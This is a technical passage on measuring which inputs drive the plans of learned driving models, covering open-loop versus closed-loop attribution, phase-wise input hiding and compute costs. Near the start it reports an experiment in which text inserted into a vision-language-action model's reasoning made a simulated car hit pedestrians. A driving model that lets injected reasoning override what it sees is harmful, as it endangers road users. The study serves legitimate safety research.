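The text about a stationary car shortened the average plan by 39 centimetres, but after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind (95% interval 17.1 to 23.0 metres). The gap grew faster than in the first row of the calculation above, where the offset rises by the same amount in each step, because each new plan started from a car that was already slower. Lost speed therefore accumulated as well as lost distance. Steady extra braking makes a gap grow with the square of time, so a gap of 2.1 metres at two seconds would reach 8.4 metres at four seconds and 18.3 metres at 5.9 seconds, which is close to the measured values.

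By contrast, the text about accelerating lengthened single plans by 8 centimetres, a small but statistically clear effect, yet made no measurable difference to the distance driven. On an empty suburban road, however, Alpamayo 1.5 failed to finish in all four trials with its own reasoning, which mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With the inserted text, it finished every time. The average change in a single plan on that road was 0.233 metres.

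Other inputs can also cancel the effect. Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle on the road and kept inserting the text about a clear road. Without the inserted text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper bounds, because Alpamayo 1.5 learned to drive on real roads and they think the unfamiliar simulated images made it rely more on the text.

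They also tested ORION, a VLA that did learn to drive in CARLA. It writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision before it plans:

| Inserted text | Planned distance over 3 s, open loop | Average speed, closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text, put back in | 0 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Accelerate | +0.172 m | 6.35 m/s |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.187 m | 8.17 m/s |
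| Stop for a red light | +0.220 m | 8.18 m/s |

ORION's plans do not follow the meaning of the text. Shuffling the words of one text that slowed the car barely changed its effect, and texts about stopping made the car faster. In the second row, the text about accelerating lengthened ORION's plans but slightly slowed the car when it followed them.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that the car follows the original plans in one test and the altered plans in the other, where the effects compound. With the text about accelerating, the car braked in about 23 steps per drive, whereas the model's own reasoning would have led it to brake in only 12 in the same positions. So the text increased braking in the places the car actually reached, although it lengthened the average plan along the original drive.

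The slowdown is only 0.1 m/s over three runs and could be chance. The comparison with the text about a pedestrian is better evidence. The two texts changed the average plan by nearly the same amount, 17 and 19 centimetres, but the resulting drives differed in speed by 1.8 m/s.

### When other road users react

Open-loop results can be a poor guide to how well a model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* traces the evidence back to a 2023 paper by Dauner and colleagues, who found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving quality. In that year's nuPlan competition, the method that ranked first in open loop drove poorly in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues attributed the gap to compounding errors, traffic that does not react, and situations unlike the recordings.

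Among newer models, a lower displacement error still does not guarantee a better driving score. The planner UniAD had the lowest displacement error of seven methods, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score.

These comparisons are between different models, while leave-one-out attribution compares a model with itself, so single-step scores could be a better guide than the rankings suggest. The paper cites work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship within one family of models, but the relationship did not hold across families. However, the ORION results come from a single model, and the size of the change in its plan predicted very little.

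Cutting in just ahead of another car may look safe when that car follows a recording, but a reactive car may brake suddenly or swerve, which can cause a different collision. A very cautious model looks good in recorded traffic because it stays away from everyone, but in reactive traffic it can get stuck because it never takes a gap.

In the invented scene with the slow lorry, hiding the distant car made the ego vehicle pull out to overtake. If the simulated driver of the distant car brakes in time, the drive goes well and the hidden car seems not to have mattered. If that driver keeps going, the two cars may crash. The attribution result for the distant car therefore depends on how its driver is programmed as well as on the driving model.

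Traffic lights and time limits can enlarge a small effect too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes a planner that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds and loses about 2% of its progress score in an open-loop test. Over a longer drive, the same slow driving can make the car miss a green light, wait through the whole red phase, collect penalties for slowness and finally run out of time. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results, but does not demonstrate it experimentally.

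### Effects that arrive after the plan has ended

The same invented scene contained a sign announcing a closed lane. Hiding the sign changed the planned speed by 0.1 m/s, far below the noise floor. If the ego vehicle's own lane closes 100 metres beyond the sign, no plan made near the sign reaches the closure, because a two-second plan at 6 m/s covers 12 metres.

If the engineer hides the sign for one frame, the car moves about one centimetre further. The sign is back in the next frame, so the drive is practically unchanged.

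If the engineer hides the sign until the car has passed it, the drive can change a lot. With the sign in its input, the model leaves the closed lane at the first good gap in the passing lane, long before the cones. Without the sign, it stays in the closed lane until the cones come within range. By then the passing lane may be full, and the car has to stop and wait.

This effect doesn't require a model with memory. A sign the car has already passed can still help a model that receives only current inputs, because the car has already changed lanes in response to the sign.

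If an engineer hides the inputs one at a time to find out why the car is waiting at the cones, the result will be that the cones explain the stop. That answer is correct for this moment, but the sign gets no score because it is no longer in the input.

The effect of hiding something may also grow unevenly with time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A tracker keeps a list of objects that the detector has found. It drops the vehicle only after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Hiding the vehicle from the detector for eight frames would therefore leave it on the list, while hiding it for 14 would end in a collision.

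### Hiding an input at one moment or at every moment

In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues define two versions of removal that differ in how long the input stays hidden. Both measure the expected return. Write $x$ for the situation to be explained, $\pi$ for the original agent and $\pi_S$ for the agent when it receives only the inputs in $S$. In any situation $x'$ along the way, the agent acts as follows:

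$$\text{local:}\quad \begin{cases}\pi_S(x') & \text{if } x' = x\\ \pi(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{global:}\quad \pi_S(x')\ \text{in every situation}$$

The local version shows whether the agent needed the input in this situation, given that it would have the input everywhere else. The global version measures how much the agent relies on having the input at all. Beechey and colleagues average the global result over the situations the agent normally encounters, so that it covers the agent's driving as a whole. Averaging over starting positions alone would give those positions too much weight.

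They use driving to illustrate the difference between local and global importance. A pedestrian or an approaching ambulance may matter a lot in a few situations, while road markings may matter more overall because they help in so many. Someone deciding which parts of the road system to improve would want to know global importance.

The two versions can even disagree about whether an input helps. In one of their small grid examples, an agent knows its column and its row. In one square the best move is north, but an agent that knows only its row is more likely to go east, because east is the right move in the neighbouring square. The row therefore has a negative local value in that square. Globally it is helpful, with a value of 0.64 compared with 1.43 for the column. (These are Shapley values, but the difference between local and global removal applies to leave-one-out scores as well.)

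On a small grid, an agent can return to the same square, where local removal applies again. A car on a real road almost never gets exactly the same input twice, so local removal lasts for a single frame. When the car plans ten times a second, nearly every input will look unimportant by this measure, including the lane-closed sign. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* presents a faster calculation but also uses the local version for outcomes.

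Hiding every road sign on every drive (global removal) shows how much the model depends on signs, but not whether a particular sign prevented a particular delay. To test that, the engineer has to hide only that sign, for as long as it would have been in view, and give the model everything else throughout.

### Hiding inputs for one phase of a task

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, September 2026) is the most thorough test of this middle option, though it used a robot arm, not a car. Its 30 tasks come from the LIBERO benchmark, and its model takes four types of input: images from a scene camera, images from a wrist camera, the arm's position and a written instruction.

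Kim and Park start from one successful run of each task and find the points where the arm's actions change sharply. The model produces eight actions at a time and receives no new input until the next batch, so they move each point to the nearest break between batches. This divides a task into three to six phases. Each type of input in each phase is one block, which gives 12 to 24 blocks per task.

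Hiding a block means replacing the camera image or the position with an average, or the instruction with an empty text. The whole task then runs again from the same starting position. The later images show where the arm and the objects are in the new run, not where they were in the recording. If hiding the wrist camera early makes the arm miss a cup, the cup is in a different place in all the images that follow.

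Kim and Park estimated each block's Shapley value for task success from 128 random orderings of the blocks. Closed-loop leave-one-out measures how much the chance of success falls when one block is hidden. Ranking blocks by the immediate change in action is closest to an ordinary leave-one-out score.

The deletion test measures the loss of success when the one to five highest-ranked blocks are hidden. In the insertion test, they hid everything except those blocks and measured how much success came back. Higher is better in both. The brackets contain 95% intervals:

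| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for task success | 0.810 [0.746, 0.861] | 0.104 [0.050, 0.163] |
| Closed-loop leave-one-out | 0.780 [0.697, 0.851] | 0.017 [0.002, 0.035] |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 [0.548, 0.777] | 0.030 [0.002, 0.062] |
| Random order | 0.278 [0.228, 0.325] | 0.005 [0.001, 0.009] |

In the deletion test, the most important comparison for driving is between the two simple methods, at 0.780 and 0.670. Their intervals overlap, and Kim and Park don't report a direct test of the difference. Also, one method counts successes while the other measures movement. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the longer time span alone.

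In the insertion test, closed-loop leave-one-out did much worse than the Shapley method. Redundancy would produce this gap, because when two blocks back each other up, the top-ranked selection may include neither. But all the insertion scores are low, because an arm with at most five of its blocks is nearly blind. Kim and Park treat the scores only as a relative ranking.

In 25 of the experiment's 30 tasks, the most important type of input changed from one phase to the next, so a single score for each input over the whole task would hide these changes. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the arm's own position mattered most later. In another, the instruction mattered early, and the wrist camera and position became more important later. The rankings were fairly stable when Kim and Park used grey, blurred or noisy images instead of averages. Between any two replacements,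 the top three blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%.

### Making up for an early loss

Kim and Park then looked at pairs of blocks from different phases. In about 31% of pairs, the later block helped more when the earlier one was missing, which suggests that it acted as a backup. Across 1,046 such pairs, hiding the earlier block raised the later block's contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. Some of this rise comes from selection, because Kim and Park chose these pairs for showing that pattern. As a fairer check, they repeated the measurement in new conditions for 38 of the strongest pairs. The backup effect persisted on average, though it was less consistent from pair to pair.

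In these backup pairs, the loss of the earlier input pushed the arm further and further from its original path. The average distance grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres, much like an offset that nobody corrects. Yet the arm often succeeded. Kim and Park distinguish two kinds of recovery:

- **Behavioural recovery:** the later input brings the arm back towards its original path.
- **Functional recovery:** the later input raises the chance of success, and does so more than it would if the earlier input had been available.

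They measured both in 32 matched runs per condition, for backup pairs, for pairs that work together and for control pairs with almost no interaction:

| Type of recovery | Backup pairs | Pairs that work together | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 22.9% [8.3, 39.6] | 20.0% [8.0, 32.0] | 50.0% [31.3, 68.8] |
| Functional | 81.3% [64.6, 95.8] | 6.0% [0.0, 16.0] | 18.8% [8.3, 31.3] |
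| Both | 18.8% [6.3, 33.3] | 2.0% [0.0, 6.0] | 6.3% [0.0, 12.5] |

Behavioural recovery was most common in the control pairs, so a return to the original path is poor evidence that a later input made up for an earlier loss. Functional recovery occurred in 81.3% of backup pairs, but a high figure is expected because functional recovery is defined in nearly the same way as a backup effect. Kim and Park acknowledge this and do not count the figure as a separate finding.

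A car that passes an obstacle in a different lane may also stay metres from its original path and still arrive safely. However, Kim and Park's results come from robot arms and may not apply to driving. They tested one model in simulation, defined the phases of each task from one successful run, and left out failed runs. Their scenes also contain no other drivers who react.

### The nearest experiments on driving

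Researchers have removed inputs from learned driving models in closed loop. Li, Li and colleagues switched off whole types of input in CARLA, and Banerjee and colleagues let a model drive with only one vehicle in its input. Both groups kept the inputs hidden for entire drives. No study seems to hide inputs from a learned driving model phase by phase and let it drive on from the altered positions.

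The closest experiment uses a rule-based controller instead. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car that has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five other vehicles have the right of way. The controller looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. The researchers inserted errors between the sensing software and the controller, such as missing vehicles, nonexistent vehicles, delays and blind areas. They ran 8,695 simulations without these errors and 9,661 with them.

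Hiding a crossing vehicle from the car made the odds of a collision 5.2 times as high as without errors. This is effectively a closed-loop leave-one-out test, because the hidden vehicle stays on the road and the car can still hit it.

They also compared lasting errors with intermittent ones. For a lasting error, one random draw at the start of a run determined whether the error was present throughout. For an intermittent error, the program drew again in every control cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds. At the same probability, both versions produce the same total amount of error on average, but lasting errors concentrate it in a few runs. Lasting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. This supports the point about the lane-closed sign, that hiding something continuously does more harm than hiding it for the same total time in scattered moments.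 But the figures combine all six types of error, so they don't establish how large the difference is for hidden vehicles alone.

Nascimento and colleagues also report results for each crossing vehicle. Errors involving the first vehicle raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while errors involving the third cut them to about a quarter. These figures aren't leave-one-out scores, because they combine runs in which a vehicle was hidden with runs in which the car detected a vehicle that wasn't there.

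Their results for distance are harder to trust. On average, the car passed 1.62 metres closer to the nearest vehicle than without errors when the errors had a 1% probability, and 1.52 metres closer when they had a 25% probability. A lasting error with a 1% probability affects only 1 in 100 runs, so it should barely change the average. The runs with and without errors may have differed in some other way.

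### What closed-loop scores depend on

A closed-loop score depends on the simulator, controller and scoring rule as well as the model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists controller details, simulator physics and chance among the reasons closed-loop results differ from open-loop ones. In *VLADriveBench*, for example, ORION's plans passed through a controller for steering, throttle and brakes and then through CARLA's physics. For Alpamayo, the software calculated the next position and speed and moved the car there directly. The cars therefore responded differently, so the two models' closed-loop results are not strictly comparable.

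Scoring rules can matter as much. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under a rule that penalises slow driving heavily and 73.86 under one that reports slow driving separately. If hiding an input makes the car slower, that input will look valuable under the first rule and much less valuable under the second.

The survey recommends testing a model on real recordings and in a simulator with reactive traffic. The same advice suits attribution, because single plans from real images show whether an input affects the model outside the simulator, and rollouts show how the effect develops as the car drives on.

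Driving scores also vary by chance. The same model can differ by about five points between runs with different random seeds, so a single pair of drives won't reliably show the effect of an input worth three points. In a control from *VLADriveBench*, putting Alpamayo's own text back in left every individual plan unchanged, but after 5.9 seconds of driving the car was on average 0.6 metres behind. A closed-loop effect of that size may therefore be only noise.

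Rerunning a drive can also make an irrelevant input look important. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes this problem for language-model agents. If a researcher changes an early step and lets the agent continue, the agent makes all its later random choices again. Suppose a car crashed because of an unlucky random variation in its plan at second eight. If an engineer reruns the drive with a harmless billboard hidden from second two onwards, the variation at second eight will be different and the crash will often disappear, so the billboard will seem to have caused it.

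A simple safeguard is to repeat the drive from second two with nothing hidden and compare the two sets of runs. Using the same random seeds in both, as Kim and Park did within each random order, also helps, but only until the drives diverge, because the same random number then applies to a different situation. *Causal Agent Replay* instead takes the cause to be the latest step at which a new choice still reliably changes the outcome.

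Even a reliable closed-loop score may not answer the question people asked. At 6 m/s, the car takes about 17 seconds to get from the lane-closed sign to the cones, and makes about 170 plans on the way. If hiding the sign delays the trip by half a minute, the sign mattered for the trip, but the delay doesn't show which of the 170 plans would have been different or why the car braked at a particular moment.

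*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses a language model for this step. The model writes an explanation of a driving situation from the results of altered simulations. This raised the explanations' rated correctness by 7.67% to 17.83%, depending on the language model. The ratings measure agreement with an expert's account of the situation, not whether a particular input changed a particular plan.

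An engineer can get closer to the single decision by hiding the input for shorter periods. If hiding the sign for its whole time in view causes the delay, the next rollouts can hide it only in the first half of that time, then only in the second. Once the period is short enough, ordinary leave-one-out scores within it can show which plans changed. This may fail if the car needs to see the sign in only one of the halves, because hiding either half alone would then cause no delay.

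## The cost of repeated forward passes

Leave-one-out attribution needs one extra forward pass per object, which takes little compute for a single plan from a small model. The compute grows quickly when an engineer wants scores for a whole drive, for combinations of objects or for effects that build up over time. For example, a 20-second drive with ten plans a second has 200 frames. If the same 30 objects stay within range throughout, scoring each object in every frame takes 6,000 extra passes. Thirty is about the most objects that a car detects with its own sensors, according to *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*.

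| Test | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Hide each object once in one frame | 31 |
| Hide every pair of objects in one frame | 435 |
| Hide every possible subset of objects in one frame | 1,073,741,824 |
| Hide each object once in every frame of a recording | 6,200 |
| Hide each object for a whole closed-loop drive | 6,000 |
| Hide each object at each frame and let the car drive on to the end | 603,000 |

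The 6,000 passes come from 30 rollouts of 200 plans each, and the simulator also has to move the traffic and produce new sensor data at every step. In the last row, 30 rollouts start from each of the 200 frames. A rollout from the first frame contains 200 plans and one from the last frame contains one, so the average is 100.5 and the total is 30 × 200 × 100.5 = 603,000 passes.

Models that sample their output must be run several times per test. Testing Alpamayo 1 with three random seeds took Panda and colleagues 9,816 runs, and the ranking of the objects still changed a lot between seeds. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Ten runs per test would raise the 6,200 passes to 62,000 and the 603,000 to about six million.

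Closed-loop results need even more repetition if the engineer only records whether the car crashed. With 200 passes per rollout, running 100 rollouts for each of 30 hidden objects and 100 with nothing hidden takes 31 × 100 × 200 = 620,000 passes. If the car crashes in about half the rollouts, each measured crash rate still has a standard error of five percentage points.

Computing a Shapley value exactly requires evaluating every subset of units, so researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of orders. For $N$ units and $L$ orders, this takes $L(N+1)$ evaluations. Kim and Park, who hid inputs from a robot arm phase by phase, used 128 orders. Half of their tasks had 20 blocks, and each of these took 128 × 21 = 2,688 rollouts, compared with 1,048,576 for every subset. All 30 tasks took 77,568 rollouts for one type of replacement, and they tried four types.

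They tested whether 128 orders are sufficient on artificial games small enough to calculate the exact values. The average error was below 0.03, and the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89.

Leave-one-out needs only 21 rollouts for 20 blocks if each is run once. But a single rollout either succeeds or fails, so it gives a poor estimate of the chance of success. If the engineer repeats each of the 21 rollouts 128 times, leave-one-out takes 2,688 rollouts, as many as sampled Shapley values with 128 orders. Sampled Shapley values therefore don't need many more rollouts when chance makes repetition necessary anyway. The difference is large for one frame and a planner with little noise. With 30 objects, leave-one-out takes 31 passes, while sampled Shapley values with 128 orders take 3,968.

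### Total computation and delay

The time for one pass varies widely between models. *GridDriver* (2026) reports 32.7 milliseconds for the planning stage of a language-based planner, not counting the encoder that processes the sensor data. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, measured 717 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5 and cut this to 151 milliseconds. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists 430 milliseconds for SimLingo and 10.5 seconds for AutoVLA in its slow mode. The table shows how long the passes would take if run one after another. The figures come from different hardware, so they aren't a fair comparison of the models.

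| Model | One pass | 31 passes | 6,200 passes | 603,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridDriver, planning stage | 0.033 s | 1.0 s | 3.4 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | 0.151 s | 4.7 s | 16 minutes | 25 hours |
| SimLingo | 0.430 s | 13 s | 44 minutes | 3 days |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.717 s | 22 s | 74 minutes | 5 days |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 5.4 minutes | 18 hours | 73 days |

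Running the passes in parallel can make the delay much shorter than the total computing time. The 31 passes for one frame don't depend on each other, so 31 processors could finish them in about the time one pass takes. All 6,200 passes over a recording can also run in parallel, unless the model is recurrent and needs the hidden state from the previous frame.

In closed loop, the model can't make plan 50 until plan 49 has moved the car. The engineer can run 30 rollouts side by side, but each still consists of 200 steps in order, which take Alpamayo 1.5 at least 143 seconds however many processors are available. Hiding each object for a whole drive takes slightly fewer passes than scoring every frame of a recording, but the shortest possible delay is therefore 200 times as long.

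The delay matters most inside the car. A system that plans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per plan, which is enough time for three passes of GridDriver's planning stage but not for a single pass of Alpamayo 1.5. An explanation for a passenger could arrive a few seconds late. But *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling* also proposes using the scores to decide which objects should get more sensing and computing, and late scores are useless for that.

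Someone investigating a single incident can usually wait for the results. Scoring every frame of the 20 seconds takes Alpamayo 1.5 little more than an hour on one graphics card. Even 603,000 passes would take under four hours on 32 cards, plus the time for simulation. Large studies are also practical with a small planner. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, for example, removed every object in turn from more than 80,000 scenes.

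Computing time becomes a problem again when a company wants to screen all its recordings. A thousand hours of driving contain 36 million frames. With 30 objects in each frame, removing them one at a time requires about 1.1 billion passes, which would take Alpamayo 1.5 about 25 years on one GPU.

### Batching and reusing computation

Batching means running several versions of a scene through the model at once. A small planner working on one scene leaves most of a graphics card idle, so 31 versions may take little longer than one. Batching reduces the delay but not the amount of arithmetic, and it changes the scores only through rounding. It helps less with a large vision-language-action model, which may keep the card busy with a single scene.

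Rounding is rarely a concern. *GridDriver* sped up its planner with several software changes, including less precise numbers, and no waypoint moved by more than 3.2 centimetres over 4,405 frames.

Another way to reduce computation is to avoid repeating work that hiding the object doesn't affect. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) develops this and several other shortcuts for language models that answer questions about a text. Its leave-one-out score is the drop in the log-probability of the model's answer when one sentence or paragraph is removed.

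In these models, the internal results for each word depend only on the words before it. If the engineer removes the eighth of ten paragraphs, the results for the first seven stay valid, so the model can reuse them. This saves about half the arithmetic on average. In practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast, with only tiny numerical differences.

A VLA that reads its images as one sequence can reuse computation in the same way, but it saves less the earlier the object appears. It can reuse nearly everything if a pedestrian is visible only in the last image, but almost nothing if the pedestrian appears in the first. PlanT 2.0 can't reuse computation this way because each entry in its list can affect every other entry from the first layer on.

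FlashDrive also gains some of its speed by reusing stored results, since successive plans share video frames and context. In leave-one-out, the results stored from the original scene still contain information about the hidden object. The engineer would have to keep a separate store for each of the 31 hidden objects, or information about the pedestrian would carry over into the scene where it is hidden. Rerunning only the planning stage, as Guo and colleagues did with SparseDrive, carries the same risk.

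Closed-loop tests allow reuse without this error. A rollout that hides an object at frame 150 is identical to the original drive until then, so it can start from a simulator state saved at that frame. The total of 603,000 passes already assumes this reuse. Starting every rollout from the beginning would take 1.2 million passes.

### Grouping objects and splitting the groups

An engineer can hide objects in groups, then test objects one by one only in the groups that change the plan. With 30 objects in six groups of five, testing the groups takes seven passes, including one with nothing hidden. If two groups change the plan, testing their ten members takes ten more. The total is 17 passes instead of 31, and the saving grows with the number of objects.

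Liu and colleagues tested this on paragraphs and sentences with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so discarding low-scoring paragraphs lost little.

The effects of objects in traffic may not combine so simply. One car may make the model slow down while another makes it speed up, and hiding both could leave the plan unchanged. Redundancy causes a different error, which depends on how the objects are grouped. Hiding the two cars at the T-junction as one group reveals their influence, which ordinary leave-one-out would miss, but if they are in different groups, both groups score zero and the engineer discards them.

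It is sensible to also remove objects as a group when any one of them could cause the same behaviour, such as all the cars approaching on one road. If the group scores high but no single member does, the difference reflects redundancy among the objects rather than an error.

### Estimating a removal from the gradient

The gradient of a model's output shows how much the output would respond to a very small change in each input number. For the planned speed $v$, it gives a first-order estimate of what hiding object $i$ would do:

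$$v(x_{-i}) - v(x) \approx \nabla v(x) \cdot (x_{-i} - x)$$

One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient and takes a small multiple of the compute of a forward pass. Estimating the effect of removing each object then takes only a multiplication. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses this estimate to avoid rerunning a network for every hidden region of a video.

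The engineer has to take the gradient of the plan rather than of the leave-one-out score, because the score is a distance that is zero when nothing is hidden and has no useful slope there. A trajectory of 64 waypoints has 128 coordinates, and the simplest version runs a separate backward pass for each, which is more work than hiding 30 objects one at a time. The gradient saves computation when the output is a single number, such as the planned speed, or when the inputs are thousands of small image regions.

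The gradient estimate assumes that hiding something changes the input only slightly, but a pedestrian who covers a small part of the image can still determine the plan. Suppose a model's planned speed falls from 10 to 2 m/s as a pedestrian comes half into view, and stays at 2 m/s as the rest of the pedestrian appears. With the pedestrian fully visible, a slight change to the input doesn't affect the planned speed, so the gradient estimate is zero, even though hiding the pedestrian would raise the speed by 8 m/s.

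*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in the attention step. Attention converts raw scores into shares that add up to one. When several scores are large and similar, their shares are nearly equal and the slope carries little information, although removing one input may have a strong effect.

You et al. show that layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of the gradient method that divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network, can give results that depend on irrelevant details of the calculation. For example, if a model multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, setting any one of them to zero changes the output by 24, so all three have the same leave-one-out score. One version of relevance propagation assigns them 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first,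 but 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. A plain gradient estimate gets this example right because the product changes in proportion to each input.

Higher-order terms can capture some of the curvature that a gradient misses. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, hide each piece of text gradually, with a weight that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully hidden). They calculate the first-order effect exactly and estimate the higher-order effects from random combinations of weights. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, the number of model evaluations needed for a largest error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to

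$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method using the same kind of information can do better by more than a constant factor.

This method is unlikely to save computation for 30 objects. Ignoring the constant, an error of 0.01 corresponds to about 215 evaluations, and each takes more computation than an ordinary pass. The method could save computation when the units are very small. The main network of Alpamayo 1 processes a sequence of 3,006 entries, so hiding each entry separately would take 3,007 passes. But Liaw and colleagues tested their method on a small language model with 12 passages of text, where they say brute force may be faster. Nobody has yet shown that driving models are stable in the sense the method requires.

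Attention weights take less computation than any of these estimates because the original forward pass already produces them, but in PlanT 2.0 they missed about half the relevant objects when there were two.

### Smaller stand-in models

Another option is to run the removals on a smaller model and assume that the larger one would react similarly. Liu and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter one.

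The small model can also serve as a filter, scoring every candidate so that the large model needs to rescore only the highest-ranked ones. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest, they retained 85% of the passages that mattered most to the large model. Rescoring can correct errors only among the passages kept, so any important passage that the filter discards is lost.

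Combining such shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast. The results still matched the large model's leave-one-out scores better than attention weights or gradients did.

These figures may be too optimistic for driving. In question answering, a few passages usually contain the answer, and any competent model has to use them. Driving models can differ more in which inputs they react to. Liu and colleagues also gave the small model the large model's answer and measured the probability the small model assigned to it with each passage removed. A driving model that generates its trajectory from random noise doesn't directly provide a probability for another model's plan, so the engineer would have to compare the small model's own plans with and without each input.

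*RT-VLA* (2026), a faster model trained to imitate SimLingo, is a natural candidate for a stand-in. Its developers report that it preserves SimLingo's main driving behaviour, but in one highway scene RT-VLA had completed the route after 3.25 seconds, while SimLingo was still changing lanes. Two models can also make the same manoeuvre for different reasons. Even the retrained copies of QEANet barely agreed on which road users were helpful. An engineer should therefore compare a stand-in's scores with real removals on the large model before relying on them.

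### Predicting the scores without running the planner

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling* replaces reruns of the Autoware planner with a predictor. The planner takes about 160 milliseconds to plan a trajectory, so testing 30 objects one after another takes about 4.8 seconds. The predictor, a set of decision trees trained on add-one-in scores from 10,000 scenes, takes 0.9 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor, or 27 milliseconds for 30 objects.

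The predictor's inputs are the ego vehicle's position, heading, speed and destination, and the object's size, type, position, heading, speed and path over the next ten seconds. On scenes it hadn't trained on, its root mean square error was 0.5 metres and its R² was 0.79, so it accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores. These figures imply that always guessing the average score would give an error of about 1.1 metres, roughly twice the predictor's.

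The predictor is accurate enough to separate an object with a score of six metres from one that has no effect. It is less convincing near zero, which matters because the study counts any object that moves the trajectory at all as relevant. An average error also doesn't show how often the predictor gives a low score to a car that would have forced the ego vehicle to brake.

The scenes also all come from one T-junction without traffic lights, and all the objects are vehicles. The predictor describes positions by their distance from that junction and the side of it they are on, so it would need new training data to work elsewhere. It also relies on each vehicle's true future path, which a real car would have to forecast. Like the add-one-in scores it was trained on, it misses objects that matter only together.

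### Learning Shapley values for returns

Predicting an input's effect on the expected return is harder, because the effect unfolds over many steps. FastSVERL, the method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trains three networks for this purpose:

- **A behaviour network** predicts how the agent would act with some inputs hidden. During training it receives random subsets of the input and tries to match the original agent's choice. Several situations can share the same visible inputs, so it learns the average choice across them.
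- **An outcome network** predicts the return under local removal, with inputs hidden in one chosen situation only.
- **A Shapley network** predicts the Shapley values of all inputs at once. It learns to make the values of any subset add up to that subset's effect on the return.

The outcome network avoids a full rollout for every combination of situation and subset. Write $x$ for the situation to be explained, $S$ for the inputs that stay visible there, $z$ for the agent's present situation and $z'$ for the next one. The network learns to satisfy

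$$V(z \mid x, S) \approx r + \gamma\, V(z' \mid x, S)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The network's own estimate for the next situation stands in for the rest of the drive, so it can learn from single steps. An engineer who wants a leave-one-out score for the return needs only this network, evaluated once with all inputs visible and once with one hidden.

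The researchers checked the networks' accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 situations, where they could calculate the exact values. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, so typical errors were below 0.1. The networks build on each other, so errors in an earlier one made the later ones less accurate.

They also trained the behaviour and Shapley networks on larger versions with 24 to 36 inputs. Training took about as many updates for 36 inputs as for 24, which is encouraging. But exact values were infeasible to compute at these sizes, and a low training error only shows that the Shapley network matches the behaviour network's approximations.

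A simpler variant for explaining behaviour drops the behaviour network and instead uses one randomly chosen matching situation at each training step. In the small game, this halved training time and stopped errors from passing between networks.

None of these tests involved driving. The agents chose from a fixed list of actions, though the authors expect the method to extend to continuous ones. A car's exact situation hardly ever recurs, so ordinary driving data would rarely show what happens when the car acts on partial input there. The engineer would have to start simulations from that situation.

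Explanation networks also go out of date when the driving model changes. When the researchers trained an agent and its explanation networks together, the explanation errors rose sharply as the agent improved, unless the explanation networks were updated at least ten times for each update of the agent.

Hiding objects and rerunning the model can catch some of the errors of any shortcut. In the scene with 30 objects, the engineer can hide the five highest-ranked objects one at a time and then hide the other 25 together. Including the pass that produces the original plan, this takes seven passes instead of 31. If hiding the 25 leaves the plan unchanged, the shortcut probably didn't miss a strong influence, although opposite effects could have cancelled out. If the plan changes, the engineer can split the group to find out whether the cause is one missed object, several that can substitute for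 each other, or the model's reaction to an unusually empty road.
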